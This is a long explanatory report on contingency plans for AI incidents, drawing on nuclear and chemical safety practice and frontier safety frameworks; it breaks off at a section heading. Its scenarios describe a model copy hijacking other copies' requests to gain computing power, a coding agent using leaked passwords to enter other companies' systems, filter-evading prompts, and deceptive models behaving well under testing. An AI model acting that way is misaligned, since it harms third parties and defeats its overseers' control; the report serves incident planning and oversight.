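# Contingency plans for AI harms: what they should contain, how they limit damage and where they fail

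## What is a contingency plan for an AI system, and why does it come last?

A contingency plan for an AI system sets out in advance what the developer or operator will do once a harm has begun or a safeguard has failed. It typically lists the warning signs that trigger it, the people who may give orders, and the actions they can take, from blocking a single user to switching off the whole system. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants and corporate computer networks have had such plans for decades, and people who write them for AI borrow heavily from all three.

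An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or gets past a safeguard meant to prevent harm. A chatbot that gives a user a working recipe for nerve gas has caused an incident even if the user never makes it and nobody is hurt. Prevention stops dangerous events from starting. Mitigation makes such events less likely to cause harm, using safeguards that are already running, such as filters on a model's answers and software that monitors for suspicious use. The contingency plan is for incidents that happen despite both.

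How much a contingency plan can do depends on who holds the model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner, and users send in requests over the internet, which the developer can slow down, refuse or cut off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For that reason, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for responding to AI incidents, limits its proposals to hosted models. It describes the restrictions it proposes as "largely unenforceable" on open ones.

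### One hazard, three layers

A hosted model with extensive knowledge of biology, for example, could give a malicious user instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer can act to prevent this before anyone asks, by leaving certain material out of the training data, training the model to decline such requests, or not releasing the model.

If those measures fall short and the model will still write the recipe when someone words the request cleverly, the next step is mitigation. A filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that look like instructions for a weapon, while monitoring software flags accounts that keep trying.

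O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented scenario in which a model's filters fail. A company has offered a model with strong scientific skills for six months, and its filters have worked. Then the weights of another company's powerful model leak, and people use the leaked model to write prompts that get past the first company's filters faster than it can patch them. Its model gives dangerous answers, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Monitoring software detects the surge and automatically removes the users it has flagged, and the security team calls an emergency meeting. The company considers keeping the service open for a list of approved customers but decides against it, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model entirely, moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators, and alerts government agencies and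 other developers. It restores service only after retraining its detection systems and testing the repair.

The company in this story does nearly everything right, but its plan only stops further dangerous answers. It can't take back the rabies process the AI system has already given out.

These terms mean different things in different fields. Nuclear engineers count emergency response outside the plant as "mitigation", and chemical engineers count evacuation as mitigation too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses "emergency preparedness" mainly for measures that make a catastrophe less likely, and compares these to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes. In this report, the contingency plan is the fire escape. Mitigation ends where the running safeguards fail, and the plan covers whatever people do after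 that. Chinese emergency law has four phases, with about the same boundary between the second and third. The first two are prevention and preparedness, then monitoring and early warning. The last two are response and rescue, then recovery and reconstruction.

### Where the order comes from

Defence in depth is the engineering practice of stacking protections so that no single failure leads to harm by itself. The idea began in military strategy, and the nuclear industry turned it into a method. The classic account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), better known as INSAG-10, which the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

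Early reactor safety had three levels: cautious design with wide margins, control systems that catch abnormal operation, and engineered safety features for the accidents that designers had foreseen. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in the United States suffered a severe core melt. Studies of such accidents showed that there is usually substantial time between the first fault and the point when damage to the core can no longer be prevented. The industry therefore added procedures for using that time, along with emergency plans on and off the site. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 drew further attention to the effects of accidents off the site. Emergency response, which is the last part of the scheme to be used in an accident, was also the last to be added.

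The advisory group's version has five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the design allows for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
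| 4 | Control severe conditions, stop the accident from progressing and limit its consequences | Complementary measures; accident management |
| 5 | Limit the radiological consequences of a significant release | Off-site emergency response |

Prevention comes first in this scheme because measures that keep a plant in its normal state are generally more effective and predictable than measures that deal with a departure from it. Equipment tends to perform worse once conditions leave the range that engineers know well. Similarly, an AI developer who has just learned that the filters do not work has some reason to doubt the monitoring that the response will have to rely on.

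The advisory group also said that operators may not use accident management to "excuse design deficiencies at prior levels", and that having several levels in good order does not justify running a plant while another is missing. By the same logic, a developer cannot defend a weak filter by saying they could always switch the model off. The group also considered it inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss off-site emergency plans because the earlier levels look strong.

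The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels. IAEA guidance on small modular reactors also keeps five levels, and calls for a focus on improving mitigation as well as prevention.

An AI developer's contingency plan corresponds roughly to Level 4, accident management inside the organisation. One difference that could matter a good deal is how much time people have to respond. Most reactor accidents develop slowly, and the heat that a plant can absorb gives its staff time to work out what is wrong. Level 4 in a reactor depends on having hours before the core melts, and there may be no such delay in an AI incident. O'Brien and colleagues warn that automated systems can fail rapidly. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI security in power grids and other critical infrastructure, also list decisions at machine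 speed among the things that prevent people from intervening in time.

### Does an emergency response count as a layer?

Chemical engineers quantify the same ordering with layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Several companies developed the method in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set it out in its textbook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its first fault occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. If the result is higher than the company tolerates for an accident of that severity, the plant needs another safeguard.

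Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduced a worked example from a draft international standard. A chemical reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years. Pressure then builds up and could burst a column, releasing flammable vapour. Precautions against sparks fail one time in ten, and so does the control system that shuts off the steam. The example's analysts assign the same figure to an operator answering an alarm and to the rule that keeps people out of the area. A relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The sum is

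0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per year,

or one chance in ten million each year.

The result depends on which safeguards may be included in the multiplication. Under the draft standard, a safeguard qualifies as an independent protection layer only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold, is available at least 90 per cent of the time, works independently of the other layers and can be tested regularly.

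Emergency response seldom qualifies as a protection layer, though no blanket rule excludes it. The draft standard lists evacuation procedures among the safeguards that may reduce the severity of an event without preventing it, and leaves analysts to choose a failure probability. British guidance is stricter. After an overfilled petrol tank at Buncefield in England caused explosions and a fire that burned for five days, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* advised "great care" before giving any credit to warning systems and evacuation. A siren can't detect an overflow, so it can count only as part of a layer that also includes a way to detect one. That combination may qualify when analysts estimate the risk to one individual, but not when they estimate the risk to everyone in the area, because evacuation may be only partly effective.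 In the second case, they should allow for evacuation when estimating how many people an explosion would hurt, but not when estimating how often explosions happen.

Prevention and mitigation change how often harm occurs. The contingency plan comes last because the response begins after containment has failed, when it can change only the size of the loss. On average, the two approaches can be worth the same. For example, an accident that costs £100 million once in ten years costs an average of £10 million a year, and halving either the frequency or the damage reduces that to £5 million. But limiting the damage doesn't prevent the accident, and some harms can't be made smaller.

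The distinction between preventing an incident and limiting its damage is a little less sharp for AI. Many AI incidents are a series of separate harms, such as thousands of fraudulent messages from the same hijacked agent, rather than a single event like a tank explosion. If the developer cuts off the agent after the first hundred messages, the incident has still happened, but the contingency plan has prevented the rest of the messages.

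A response also depends on people under pressure. The British group broke an operator's answer to an alarm into four steps: observing it, diagnosing the fault, planning what to do and acting. The operator has to finish all four before the process passes the point of no return, and the group warned analysts not to assume that the right response will be obvious to someone who has never seen that alarm. It let analysts claim a failure rate no lower than one in ten for an ordinary alarm with a human response. Frederickson's draft standard lists a failure rate of about one in a hundred for trained people without stress, but people under stress fail between half the time and every time. A response that fails half the time can at most halve the risk, while one that fails one time in ten can reduce it up to tenfold.

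These are rough planning values for plant operators, and an AI company's security team might do better or worse. Few industries could supply better numbers. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, report that most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Bridges and Dowell helped to invent the method, and their rule is that human action earns no credit until the company has validated and documented it. By that standard, an untested contingency plan would earn no credit in the calculation.

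### Why have a plan at all?

A developer still has reason to plan a response, even an unreliable one, because prevention works only against dangers that somebody has thought of. O'Brien and colleagues give two broad reasons to expect that some dangers will appear only after a model is in use.

Testing before release misses some dangers. The methods are new, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than any team can try. Some dangers appear only after release, when a model is exposed to other automated systems, unforeseen kinds of misuse and attackers with plenty of time. Other harms build up slowly, as when job losses leave a critical industry more vulnerable. O'Brien and colleagues add that a deceptive model could recognize that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

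The other reason is that a model's abilities can grow after release. Outside developers connect it to search engines and other software, wrap it in programs that let it pursue a goal over many steps, or find better ways to prompt it. The developer also releases small updates, which may not go through the full set of tests. These changes can arrive much faster than a new base model, which takes months to build. In another of the invented scenarios from 2023, a company leaves its tested model unchanged but raises the number of requests that users may send per hour. Autonomous agents, which string requests together, had kept stalling at the old limit and now become practical. Startups sell them to the public, and soon somebody is running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except certain safety-critical customers, and keeps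 it in place for several months while it tracks down the people responsible.

Agents of this kind have since become ordinary products, so the scenario has held up as a description of how abilities arrive. It is weaker evidence of how often those abilities cause serious harm, because O'Brien and colleagues were illustrating a mechanism and did not try to measure how often it occurs.

Older industries have had the same experience with systems they knew far better. Before the Buncefield accident, according to Bridges and colleagues, most analysts asked to imagine an overfilled petrol tank would have predicted a serious but local fire, with a pool of fuel burning inside the retaining wall. Few would have expected massive explosions, because they thought petrol did not explode easily in the open. They would have underestimated the consequences and judged some of today's standard safeguards excessive.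 The error came from the profession's shared beliefs, not from carelessness, so more effort spent on the same analysis would not have found the danger.

The best evidence on whether a written plan beats a capable team improvising comes from nuclear power, and it is modest. A study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, compared a formal emergency programme with an ad hoc response at two representative power plant sites. The formal programme gave the population a lower total radiation dose in every analysis. This suggests that even a fallible plan is better than none, but the comparison came from a model and covered only two sites, so it is stronger evidence that planning lowers the dose than of how much it does so.

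### How layers fail together

The appeal of several layers is arithmetical. Suppose that prevention, mitigation and the contingency plan each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of cases, or one time in 1,000. Three mediocre safeguards appear to make one excellent one.

The figure for the plan is probably too optimistic. If people under stress fail between half the time and every time, as in Frederickson's table, the chance that all three layers fail rises to between one in 200 and one in 100. At the upper end, the plan adds no protection beyond the two earlier layers.

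A larger problem is the word "independent". Suppose that some single cause, such as a stolen administrator account, defeats all three layers at once in one case in 50. Then joint failure cannot be rarer than one in 50, however good the layers look one at a time. Working the sum through changes little. If each layer still fails one time in ten overall, with the shared cause included, then its failure rate in the remaining cases is (0.1 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98, or about 0.082. The chance that all three fail is

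0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about one in 49. That is some twenty times worse than the one in 1,000 that simple multiplication promised, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

In the same calculation, adding a fourth safeguard that also fails one time in ten and is open to the same shared cause lowers the chance of joint failure only from 0.0205 to 0.0200. If the fourth safeguard has the same failure rate but is immune to that cause, the chance falls tenfold, to about 0.002. A contingency plan's independence from the other layers may therefore matter more than how reliable it is on its own. A plan that runs on the company's chat system is of little use when intruders control that system. If the developer uses one AI model to filter answers and a copy of it to investigate incidents, a trick that works on the filter may well work on the copy too.

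For this reason, process engineers learned to distrust multiplying the failure probabilities of separate layers. Bridges and colleagues write that analysts cannot use LOPA when layers are not independent and must instead use more elaborate methods that trace how failures combine. They also bar analysts from counting the same work group twice in one scenario, because colleagues on a shift share the same information and mistakes. An AI company whose safety team designs the filters, watches the alerts and leads the emergency response would break that rule. Grattan (2019), in *Accounting for Emergent Failure Paths in LOPA*, puts a rough limit on where the method can be used. Once the target is below one accident in 10,000 years, the analysis is more likely to go wrong because it omitted effects of the whole system than because several independent faults coincided.

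Relief valves are among the most trusted devices in a chemical plant. When several companies pooled their records, they found that the valve itself failed between one time in 1,000 and one time in 50. There is often a hand-operated valve next to it that must stay open for the relief valve to work. Workers had left that valve shut between one time in 100 and one time in 25, even though a tag marked it as sealed open. Bridges and colleagues conclude that a safety layer's failure rate has to include failures of everything the layer needs to work. For an AI shutdown procedure, that would include the password, the person who knows it and the phone that wakes them.

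Larger shared causes include fire, flood and earthquake, which the IAEA's advisory group singled out because they can start an accident and disable the means of coping with it at the same time. The group was equally concerned about wrong actions by operators, which can disable several protections at once, as they did at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In AI, a shared cause may even affect several companies. Thapa and colleagues point out that organisations that look independent often rely on the same models, datasets and cloud suppliers, so one compromised supplier exposes all of them. A hospital that plans to switch to a second AI product if the first fails should therefore check whether both run on the same model.

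### Where effort pays

How many resources a contingency plan deserves is a separate question from when it takes effect. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg considered that question for the most extreme case in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They divide humanity's protection into three layers, all of which must fail for extinction to occur. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that it becomes global. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, for example because people live scattered across the planet and some have years of stored food.

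An entry on defence in depth on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, points out that because the probabilities of failure multiply, a given proportional improvement is worth the same wherever it occurs. Suppose prevention fails one time in ten and response fails one time in two, so that both fail together one time in 20. Halving either failure rate reduces joint failure to one in 40, so the better one to work on is whichever is easier to halve. An organisation that has worked on prevention for years has probably already made the easy improvements there. If its response plan is a single page that nobody has read for months, the first halving of the response failure rate might take a few weeks of staff time.

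Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significantly on all three layers. They add that some conditions, such as bad global governance, weaken several layers at once without being disasters themselves. Such conditions are another example of a shared cause, on a larger scale, and are a reason to spend on whatever the layers have in common.

Their advice only partly applies to an AI company. If extinction is the only outcome that counts, stopping a catastrophe halfway is a success. In most AI incidents, the harm people suffer before the plan takes effect also counts. Stopping an event at the first layer avoids that early harm too, an advantage the multiplication leaves out. The IAEA's priority for prevention is therefore compatible with spreading the budget across layers. Prevention should get the larger share in most settings, but the next pound should often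 go to the neglected layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also concede that the boundaries between layers are blurred. Work done years in advance, such as writing a contingency plan, can strengthen a response.

### Last for whom?

The plan comes last among the protections that a developer controls, but other protections come after it. At the fifth level of nuclear protection, for example, public authorities take over leadership from the operator. They decide whether to shelter or evacuate people and whether to restrict food, and the operator and the regulator advise them.

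AI is acquiring a similar outer layer, though a much thinner one. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which gives the state a chance to respond. Governments can use their emergency powers only on incidents they know about, so a developer's plan has to include telling them.

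Society's own ability to withstand harm and recover is the next line of defence after government. In the rabies scenario, the company can withdraw its model within the hour. But if somebody has already saved the instructions and has access to a laboratory, the outcome depends on the police, the hospitals and the supply of vaccine.

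## What should the plan specify?

O'Brien and colleagues divide a contingency plan into four phases: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They adapted the structure from a 2012 guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on handling computer security incidents, so corporate security teams will find most of it familiar.

### The four phases

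The developer writes most of the plan during preparation. It describes how its model could cause serious harm, traces each danger to a specific weakness, and lists the events that would trigger a response. It also names the response team, which should include lawyers, communications staff and outside experts as well as engineers, and states which decisions belong to each person. O'Brien and colleagues want these decision rights to ensure that the company imposes restrictions only when it needs them, and does not fail to impose them when it does. They also want training to cover dangers that nobody has identified yet. For those, staff need a general rule for judging severity, temporary restrictions they can apply while they investigate, and a person to call.

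Some preparation belongs in contracts. An emergency service that depends on the model should agree with the developer in advance on what it will use when the model is unavailable. Contracts may also promise customers a minimum uptime or deadlines for fixing faults. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions to these promises for emergencies, because penalties for downtime give the developer a financial reason to put a dangerous model back into service.

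The plan should list what the developer monitors and who reads the alerts. Sources include repeated tests of the model after release, automated checks on its inputs and outputs, reports from users and outside researchers, and the news. An analyst then sorts each alert as a real incident, a false alarm, or something harmless that resembles an attack, such as a security test the company has approved. The plan should set out how the analyst escalates real incidents and name someone who can call an emergency meeting.

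During execution, staff alert the authorities and partner companies, judge how severe the incident is, restrict the model and move users to a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the incident from spreading, from remediation, which repairs its cause. If a user has obtained a pathogen design from the model, disabling the account may contain the incident, unless the user has already circulated the design. Either way, the developer still has to repair the model, because somebody else could ask it for another design. If the plan treats containment and remediation as one step, staff might block the account and close the incident without repairing the model.

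For recovery and follow-up, the plan needs a written procedure for deciding whether the model may return to service. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for returning a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and would ideally involve outside testers. Some faults may have no reliable fix, so the plan also needs an alternative, such as permanently retiring the model. Afterwards, the company reviews what caused the incident and why its earlier analysis missed it.

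### One list of contents

Several organisations have since published more practical guides. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) revises the NIST guide. It concentrates on what an organisation should have in place and leaves out detailed instructions, which now change too often for a fixed document. For AI specifically, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), and OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025).

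China's national cybersecurity standards committee adopted its own guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's English summary, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, lists four phases: preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response, and review and improvement. These nearly match the phases of O'Brien and colleagues.

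The guides agree on most points, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they weren't developed independently. O'Brien and colleagues built on NIST's work, and OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI later did the same. The Japan AI Safety Institute also presents its framework as an extension of existing incident response. The advice rests mainly on experience with ordinary computer security, and much less on comparisons between AI companies that did and didn't follow it.

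Together, the guides support a list of eleven items.

| Item | What to write down | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | The harms that the plan covers, and a general entry for surprises | Teams argue about whose problem it is |
| Severity levels | A scale, with a time limit for each level | Staff handle incidents in order of arrival, and a serious one waits |
| Triggers | The observable events that start the response | Several people notice the signs and each assumes that someone else has acted |
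| Named roles | One lead, deputies, and the decisions each may take | Engineers wait for approval from someone who is asleep |
| Permitted actions | Each available restriction, who may order it and how long it lasts | Staff improvise, or a temporary fix stays in place for months |
| Contacts | People inside and outside the company, with a backup channel | Intruders read the messages, or nobody can reach the victim |
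| Evidence | The records to save, and when to save them | The emergency fix destroys the clues to the cause |
| Fallbacks | What each group of users will move to | Switching off the model causes harm of its own, so managers hesitate |
| Conditions for restoring service | The tests to pass and the people who must approve | Commercial pressure sets the date |
| Review | A deadline, and an owner for each repair | The same incident happens again |
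| Rehearsal dates | When, with whom and on which scenario | Staff discover the plan's mistakes during a real incident |

Scenarios can't cover every incident. Nelson and colleagues suggest detailed procedures for the most common types, plus a few for vital tasks that staff may have to do urgently, such as rebuilding the system that checks employees' logins. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the Chinese guide has ten categories of incident, including data leaks and cyberattacks.

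OWASP proposes rating an incident's severity by scoring it from 1 to 4 on five kinds of impact, such as disruption to the system and exposure of data, and using the highest score. In its example, an incident scores 4 for data and 1 or 2 for everything else, so it counts as critical. Averaging the scores would give at most 2.4, which would make a serious leak look moderate.

OWASP's sample time limits for a critical incident are 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. Fifteen minutes seems reasonable for a hosted model, but the other two limits look optimistic when the fault is in the model itself, because retraining and testing take time. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery from cybersecurity incidents often takes weeks or months. A developer could instead promise a working fallback within eight hours and restore the full model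 once it passes its tests.

Scoring incidents one at a time can miss many small AI harms that add up to a large one. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues in *Cybersecurity 2026*, one threshold in the Chinese guide for reporting to the authorities immediately is five third-level incidents within 24 hours that affect more than 10,000 users. A company could also raise its internal severity level when an incident keeps recurring.

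### Names, records and substitutes

The plan should define roles more precisely than a list of departments does. In a sample chart from the Coalition for Secure AI, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries out the order, lawyers advise and the communications team is told. For public statements, the lawyers are accountable and the communications team does the work. Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety team, recommends that one person own the whole response and keep a single live document that everyone treats as the true record.

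The chart doesn't specify whether the commander must wait for a lawyer who can't be reached. A third invented scenario by O'Brien and colleagues shows why that matters. At one in the morning, a model that has been public for a week starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off most users, but the strange answers continue for the few essential customers who still have access. By five, the security staff have found that all the answers concern biological data, and they suspect a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the plan allows the leader of the night team to shut the model down without further approval, and the leader does so. Without that permission, the leader would have had to choose between exceeding their authority and letting the incident run until morning.

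The plan should also specify how long each restriction may last. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one with a two-week limit, and a permanent solution. An expiry date forces somebody to decide whether the restriction is still needed, but it shouldn't lift the restriction automatically, since the danger may still be there.

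OWASP suggests a second communication channel outside the organisation, such as Signal or WhatsApp, because intruders may control the company's own chat system. It also suggests substitute contacts in case the first person does not respond. Outsiders also need a way to reach the company. Nelson and colleagues give the example of someone calling to report that one of the company's machines is attacking their systems. They advise taking such reports seriously, which is harder if the caller reaches a customer service queue.

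Evidence is a particular problem with AI because a model may give different answers to the same input, so investigators can't count on reproducing a failure by running the request again. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping the raw answers, the user's request, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the model version and a record of every outside tool the model used. It also recommends making copies before containment. One of its containment measures is to wipe the memory of a model that remembers earlier conversations, which could erase the malicious instruction that investigators are looking for. Storage costs money, so the company has to choose what to keep, and it has to choose when it designs the system because it can't go back and record what led to an incident.

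A plan should include at least one fallback that does not depend on the same family of models, even if that means ordinary software or human staff. Earlier versions of the same model are the obvious fallback, but they may not be safe. In the night-time scenario, staff later discover that a copy of the model, not an outside hacker, had hijacked requests to other copies. A user had asked it to develop a universal antiviral drug, and it hijacked the requests to obtain more computing power. The company keeps earlier models offline too, until it knows whether they could do the same.

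### A worked entry: an agent with leaked passwords

Suppose a developer hosts a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for customers on the developer's servers and can use the internet. A shipping company that is not a customer finds the agent inside its systems, logged in with passwords that leaked onto a public website months earlier. The case and the numbers are invented, but the structure follows the guides. The developer's plan entry for such an event might look like this.

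| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent logs in, or tries to, on a system that its user has no permission to use |
| Severity | Critical if a login succeeded or staff cannot tell; high if every attempt failed |
| Triggers | A report from an outside company; an alert for a login to an address that the customer has not approved |
| Named roles | The analyst on duty starts the response. The incident lead takes over, or the deputy if the lead does not answer within five minutes |
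| Permitted actions | Analyst: freeze any session or account. Lead or deputy: cut off internet access for all agents, with a review after 72 hours, or shut down the service |
| Contacts | The affected company's security team, the cloud provider, the lawyer on call and the authorities; numbers on paper, and a chat group outside company systems |
| Evidence | A copy of the agent's workspace; the user's request, standing instructions, model version, answers, commands and network records |
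| Fallbacks | The same agent without internet access; human support for customers who run essential services |
| Conditions for restoring service | Staff know the cause; the repair passes repeated tests; the affected companies have replaced the passwords; the head of security approves |
| Review | Within two weeks of restoring service |
| Rehearsal dates | Every three months, once a year at night with the lead unreachable |

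At 2:10 a.m., an engineer at the shipping company calls the developer's emergency number to report that someone has logged in to the company's servers from one of the developer's internet addresses. The analyst on duty searches the records for that address and finds the session by 2:14. The login would be harmless if a customer had hired the agent for an authorised security test. But the engineer says nobody gave permission, and the login succeeded, so the incident is critical.

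The analyst now has to stop the agent without losing the evidence, so the entry lets them freeze the session, which halts the agent and keeps the contents of its workspace for copying later. Copying everything first, as the Coalition for Secure AI advises, would give the agent more time inside the shipping company, and deleting the session would destroy the agent's working files. If freezing fails, the analyst should cut the connection and accept some loss of evidence, because the intrusion is continuing and the network records are stored elsewhere.

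The analyst calls the incident lead at 2:15, gets no answer and starts searching for similar sessions. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search at this point can let an incident continue unnoticed on other targets. The analyst finds three more agents, working for three different customers, that have used leaked passwords on other companies' systems, so blocking one customer would not be enough. The deputy takes over at 2:20 and cuts off internet access for every agent at 2:22. That is twelve minutes after the 2:10 call, within OWASP's limit.

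Anyone else who has found the shipping company's passwords can still use them, and the developer can't change them. The deputy sends each victim, including the shipping company, a list of the accounts the agent entered there, the times and the commands it ran. Nobody at the developer logs in to check the damage, since that would be a second unauthorised entry. The lawyer on call works out which authorities to notify.

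Customers can still use the agent on files they upload. Customers who run essential services get a phone call first, and the rest get an email and a notice on the website. The developer doesn't move anyone to the previous version of the agent, because it might behave the same way.

Over the next few days, engineers read the saved sessions. In each one, the agent could not finish its task without a file on another company's server, so it searched the web, found a password and used it. None of the customers had asked for this. The engineers restrict the agent to addresses that the customer has approved and add a filter that blocks passwords the customer did not supply. Retraining the model to stop at such obstacles will take longer.

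Testing the repair takes more than one successful run. Suppose that the engineers replay the original tasks on a sealed copy of the old system, and the agent uses a stolen password in one run out of 50. Ten clean runs after the repair would then mean very little. Even if the repair had done nothing, the chance of seeing no misuse in ten runs would be

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or 82 per cent. With 150 clean runs, the figure falls to

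0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so a useless repair would pass only about one time in 20. The entry should therefore state the number of test runs in advance, before anyone is under pressure to reopen. The engineers should also test new tasks, because a repair may work only on the cases that inspired it.

The head of security then approves restoring access in stages. One customer in 20 regains internet access for two days, under closer monitoring than usual, and everyone else follows if no agent attempts a forbidden login. If one does, the deputy cuts off access again. The incident ends when the last stage has passed and the affected companies have confirmed that they replaced their passwords. A shipping company noticed the intrusion before the developer did, so the reviewers have to find out why the alert for unapproved addresses failed to catch it. Somebody then has to repair the alert by a fixed date.

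### What companies have published

Outsiders seldom see a company's internal response plan, but the large developers do publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

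The frameworks are vague about roles and permitted actions. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. They also checked for a senior executive specifically responsible for risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related position without describing it in detail.

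Companies also tend to commit to developing safeguards later instead of specifying them now. This is especially true for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes. Most frameworks describe open research questions for that risk. The agent in the worked entry was a mild case of loss of control, since no customer had told it to use stolen passwords. A company can decide who may cut off such an agent's internet access before the research problem is solved.

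Many of the missing items, such as names, deadlines and approval rules, are easy to supply because they need no scientific breakthrough. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. On governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audits, it would score 75 per cent against a median of 20, the widest gap in the study. One explanation they offer is that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods for measuring AI risk are still being developed.

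Stelling and colleagues found that companies had revised these documents in ways that made some commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat from a commitment. A contingency plan needs the same kind of log. If a company raises the number of users an incident must affect before staff respond, it should record who made the change and why.

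The scores measure only companies' public frameworks, and a company's private plan could be much better. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since an intruder would benefit from knowing the emergency phone numbers or exactly which behaviour sets off an alert. But a company could safely publish the job titles of those who may restrict a model, its time limits for doing so, its conditions for restoring service and the date of its last rehearsal.

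## When should the plan be set off, and who decides?

The analyst in the shipping company example had an easy decision, because an engineer phoned to say an intruder was already inside. Most warnings are less clear. An unusual login or a jump in complaints may mean an attack or nothing at all, and staff have to decide whether to set off the plan before they know which.

The people who decide whether to set off the plan can make two kinds of error. If they act on a false alarm, they restrict a model that was doing no harm, which costs money and interrupts people's work. If they miss a real incident, the harm continues. Making the alerts more sensitive reduces missed incidents at first but produces more false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see too many false alarms start to assume that every alert is false, so a very sensitive system can cause them to miss real incidents.

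### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous events are rare, so even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that a developer's agents run ten million sessions in five months and that one session in 100,000 is dangerous, which makes 100 in all. The monitoring software catches 99 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only one harmless session in 1,000. It raises 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

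99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or slightly less than one in 100. Catching every dangerous session would add just one correct alert, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would remove 9,000 false ones.

A second check greatly increases the share of alerts that are real. If reviewers keep 95 per cent of the real alerts and dismiss 99 per cent of the false ones, about 94 real and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half are now real. However, five more incidents are missed because reviewers dismiss the real alerts about them. The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its own system of this type in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four automated layers before the human response, ranging from probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation.

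*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none led to an alert at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions, so the false-alarm rate was at most a tenth of the rate in the example.

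Missed incidents are much harder to count. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many real cases the monitor missed in ordinary use. A low number of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed their misbehavior. The monitor also has to cover the activities where incidents occur. OpenAI later wrote that its monitoring had focused on coding agents rather than on research experiments, where its most serious incident began.

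### A rule for acting

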